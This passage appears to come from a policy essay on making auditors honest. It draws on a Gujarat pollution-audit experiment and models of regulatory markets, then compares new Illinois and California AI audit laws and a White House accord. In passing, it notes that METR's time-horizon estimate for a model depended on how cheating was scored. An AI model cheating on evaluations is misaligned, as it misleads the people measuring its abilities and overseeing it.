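The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers placed a random half of them under new rules. They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000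 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Random assignment and the central pool reduced *V* in the condition above, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The re-checks set *q* at 0.2, and the accuracy pay added to *L*. The re-checks also compared readings instead of verdicts, so an auditor that invented its figures risked being caught even at a clean plant.

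Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in the air, the auditors had reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and only 7% above it. The re-checks found 19% in the same range and 59% above the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors chose figures just below the limit because these would attract less attention than very low ones.

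Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks, so some false reporting continued. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme.

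Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure notices and orders to cut off utilities together made up less than 10% of its actions for readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to clean up.

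The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were real. They also introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor under the new rules started receiving it at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

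### What could carry over to AI

A flat fee from a central pool would work with any number of developers. Re-checks could work too, if a second team can test the same version of the model soon after the first. But in Gujarat, the colleges and the auditors measured pollution with the same technology and standard procedures. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, by contrast, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. Without an agreed scoring rule, an honest AI auditor could fail a re-check.

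The accuracy bonus depended more on having many auditors and measurements. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and each reported on several pollutants in three seasons. Suppose three auditors share 12 AI developers and the overseer re-checks each audit with probability 0.2. An auditor with four clients would then go a year without a re-check 41% of the time, and a single noisy result could decide which auditor earned the bonus. The overseer could learn more by repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit than by repeating a fifth of the audits in full.

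Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. If one of the three has invested in a developer and another has sold it advice, only one is left to assign. Duflo and colleagues add that where auditors first have to learn a client's books, it may be better to assign them for more than a year. This seems likely to apply to AI, since an auditor has to understand how a developer trains, tests and stores its models. But a longer assignment also gives the two sides more time to become friendly, which makes re-checks more important.

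### Paying auditors to catch violators

An overseer could also pay auditors for each violation they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this idea in a "regulatory market", which Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one to show that it meets the targets. Competition between the regulators is supposed to produce better tests.

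In the paper's model, a private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools. Companies see its decision and then choose whether to develop AI safely or cut corners. In the main example, good tools cost 1 and let the regulator catch an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a regulator without them catches nobody. The government offers a payment of 1.2.

Under "bounty incentives", the government pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. If the regulator invests, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, companies cut corners but the regulator breaks even, so it chooses not to invest. Even a bounty of 100 wouldn't change this, because companies would still behave safely whenever the regulator was able to catch them.

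Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. A regulator that invests in good tools keeps the payment and earns 0.2 after paying for them. One that doesn't invest misses the unsafe companies, loses the payment and earns 0. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good tools, unless cheap tools sometimes work, in which case it has to be higher. With two competing companies to catch and a 0.5 chance of catching each, a regulator with cheap tools would keep the payment a quarter of the time, so the government would have to offer more than 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

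The paper also simulates 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their most successful peers. With bounties, no regulator invests in good tools in the long run, and companies behave as they would without any regulatory market. With vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invest where the risk is high enough for society to prefer caution. Companies sometimes become safe out of habit. Regulators then stop paying for good tools, and unsafe behaviour can return. A much larger payment would keep more regulators investing, but it would also slow down companies whose systems pose little risk.

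Bounties fail partly because developers can see how hard the regulator is trying. If they can't, the result resembles the earlier equilibrium without commitment. Suppose an auditor spends 3 million to test a report carefully and earns 60 million for each misreport it exposes. Reports are then worth testing only if at least 5% of them are false. Bounties can therefore keep auditors working, but only as long as some developers keep misreporting.

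Vigilant incentives also have a weakness, because they depend on the government finding out when a regulator has let an unsafe company through. The model assumes that it always does. If it finds out only with probability *q*, a regulator without good tools keeps the payment whenever its failure goes undiscovered, so investing in tools is worthwhile only if *q* times the payment exceeds their cost. The government would have to discover 83% of failures if the payment were 1.2 times the cost of the tools, but only 20% if it were five times the cost. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would still need its own capacity to monitor AI companies.

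### Customers who check the regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users to the model. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In the basic version, a regulator receives funding whenever users adopt AI, even if it enforces nothing. Enforcement costs money, so the regulator always does better by not enforcing. Heavier punishments for unsafe developers don't help, because no regulator imposes them.

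The paper first considers a reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers. If users can tolerate the risk of an unsafe system, this produces some safe development and some trust. But regulators earn the reward only when they catch a violator, so once every developer complies, enforcement again costs them money with no return.

Users may do better by refusing to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. Suppose enforcement costs 3 and the regulator receives 5 in funding if all users adopt AI. If all users check its reputation, the regulator earns 2 if it enforces the rules and 0 if it doesn't, even when every developer complies. If some users always avoid AI, a good regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement only when more than 60% of users are willing to adopt AI under it.

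This remedy requires users to know which regulators are good. A bank buying an AI model could insist on an auditor it respects, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. But a model can also harm people who don't use it, and they can't put pressure on the auditor by refusing to adopt the model.

### Who chooses, pays and checks AI auditors

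Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that advocates sought the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's frontier law included it. The Illinois requirement does not begin until 2028, which leaves about a year and a half from the law's signing to train auditors and develop methods.

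The table compares the Illinois law with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |

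The Illinois General Assembly barred developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and barred developers from making the fee depend on the findings. But a developer can still replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes, so *V* is above zero. The Act doesn't provide for re-checks, and its fines apply to developers, not auditors. If *q* is zero, no penalty is large enough to satisfy the condition for honest auditing. Auditors would then need other reasons to be honest, such as their reputation or the risk of a lawsuit under other laws.

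The auditor's report must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, list the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. These details would help anyone re-checking the work. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying for security reasons, so a second team might have few working papers to examine. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it sends to the state.

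Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat reform without a new source of money. The Act already charges large developers for its administration. The legislature could collect audit fees in the same way and let the state agency assign the auditors and commission re-checks.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry law became Chapter 178 of the state's 2026 statutes on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

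A registry doesn't by itself change who chooses or pays an auditor, but it can give the state some control over who may do the work. An earlier version of the bill, from March 2026, included a ban on conflicts of interest, according to AGORA's machine-generated summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the July 2025 version let the public report auditor misconduct to a state agency, which expected the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Complaints are a weak substitute for random re-checks, because outsiders rarely see the evidence behind an audit.

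The 2025 version also covered only audits required by another state statute, according to a California Assembly analysis. California's frontier law requires no audits, so under that version the registry's rules would not have applied to an audit that a frontier developer commissioned voluntarily. The legislature changed the bill's title from "enrollment" to "registration" before passing it, and may have changed these details too.

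President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not legally prevent a company from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

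The accord is also unlikely to replace the audits in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.
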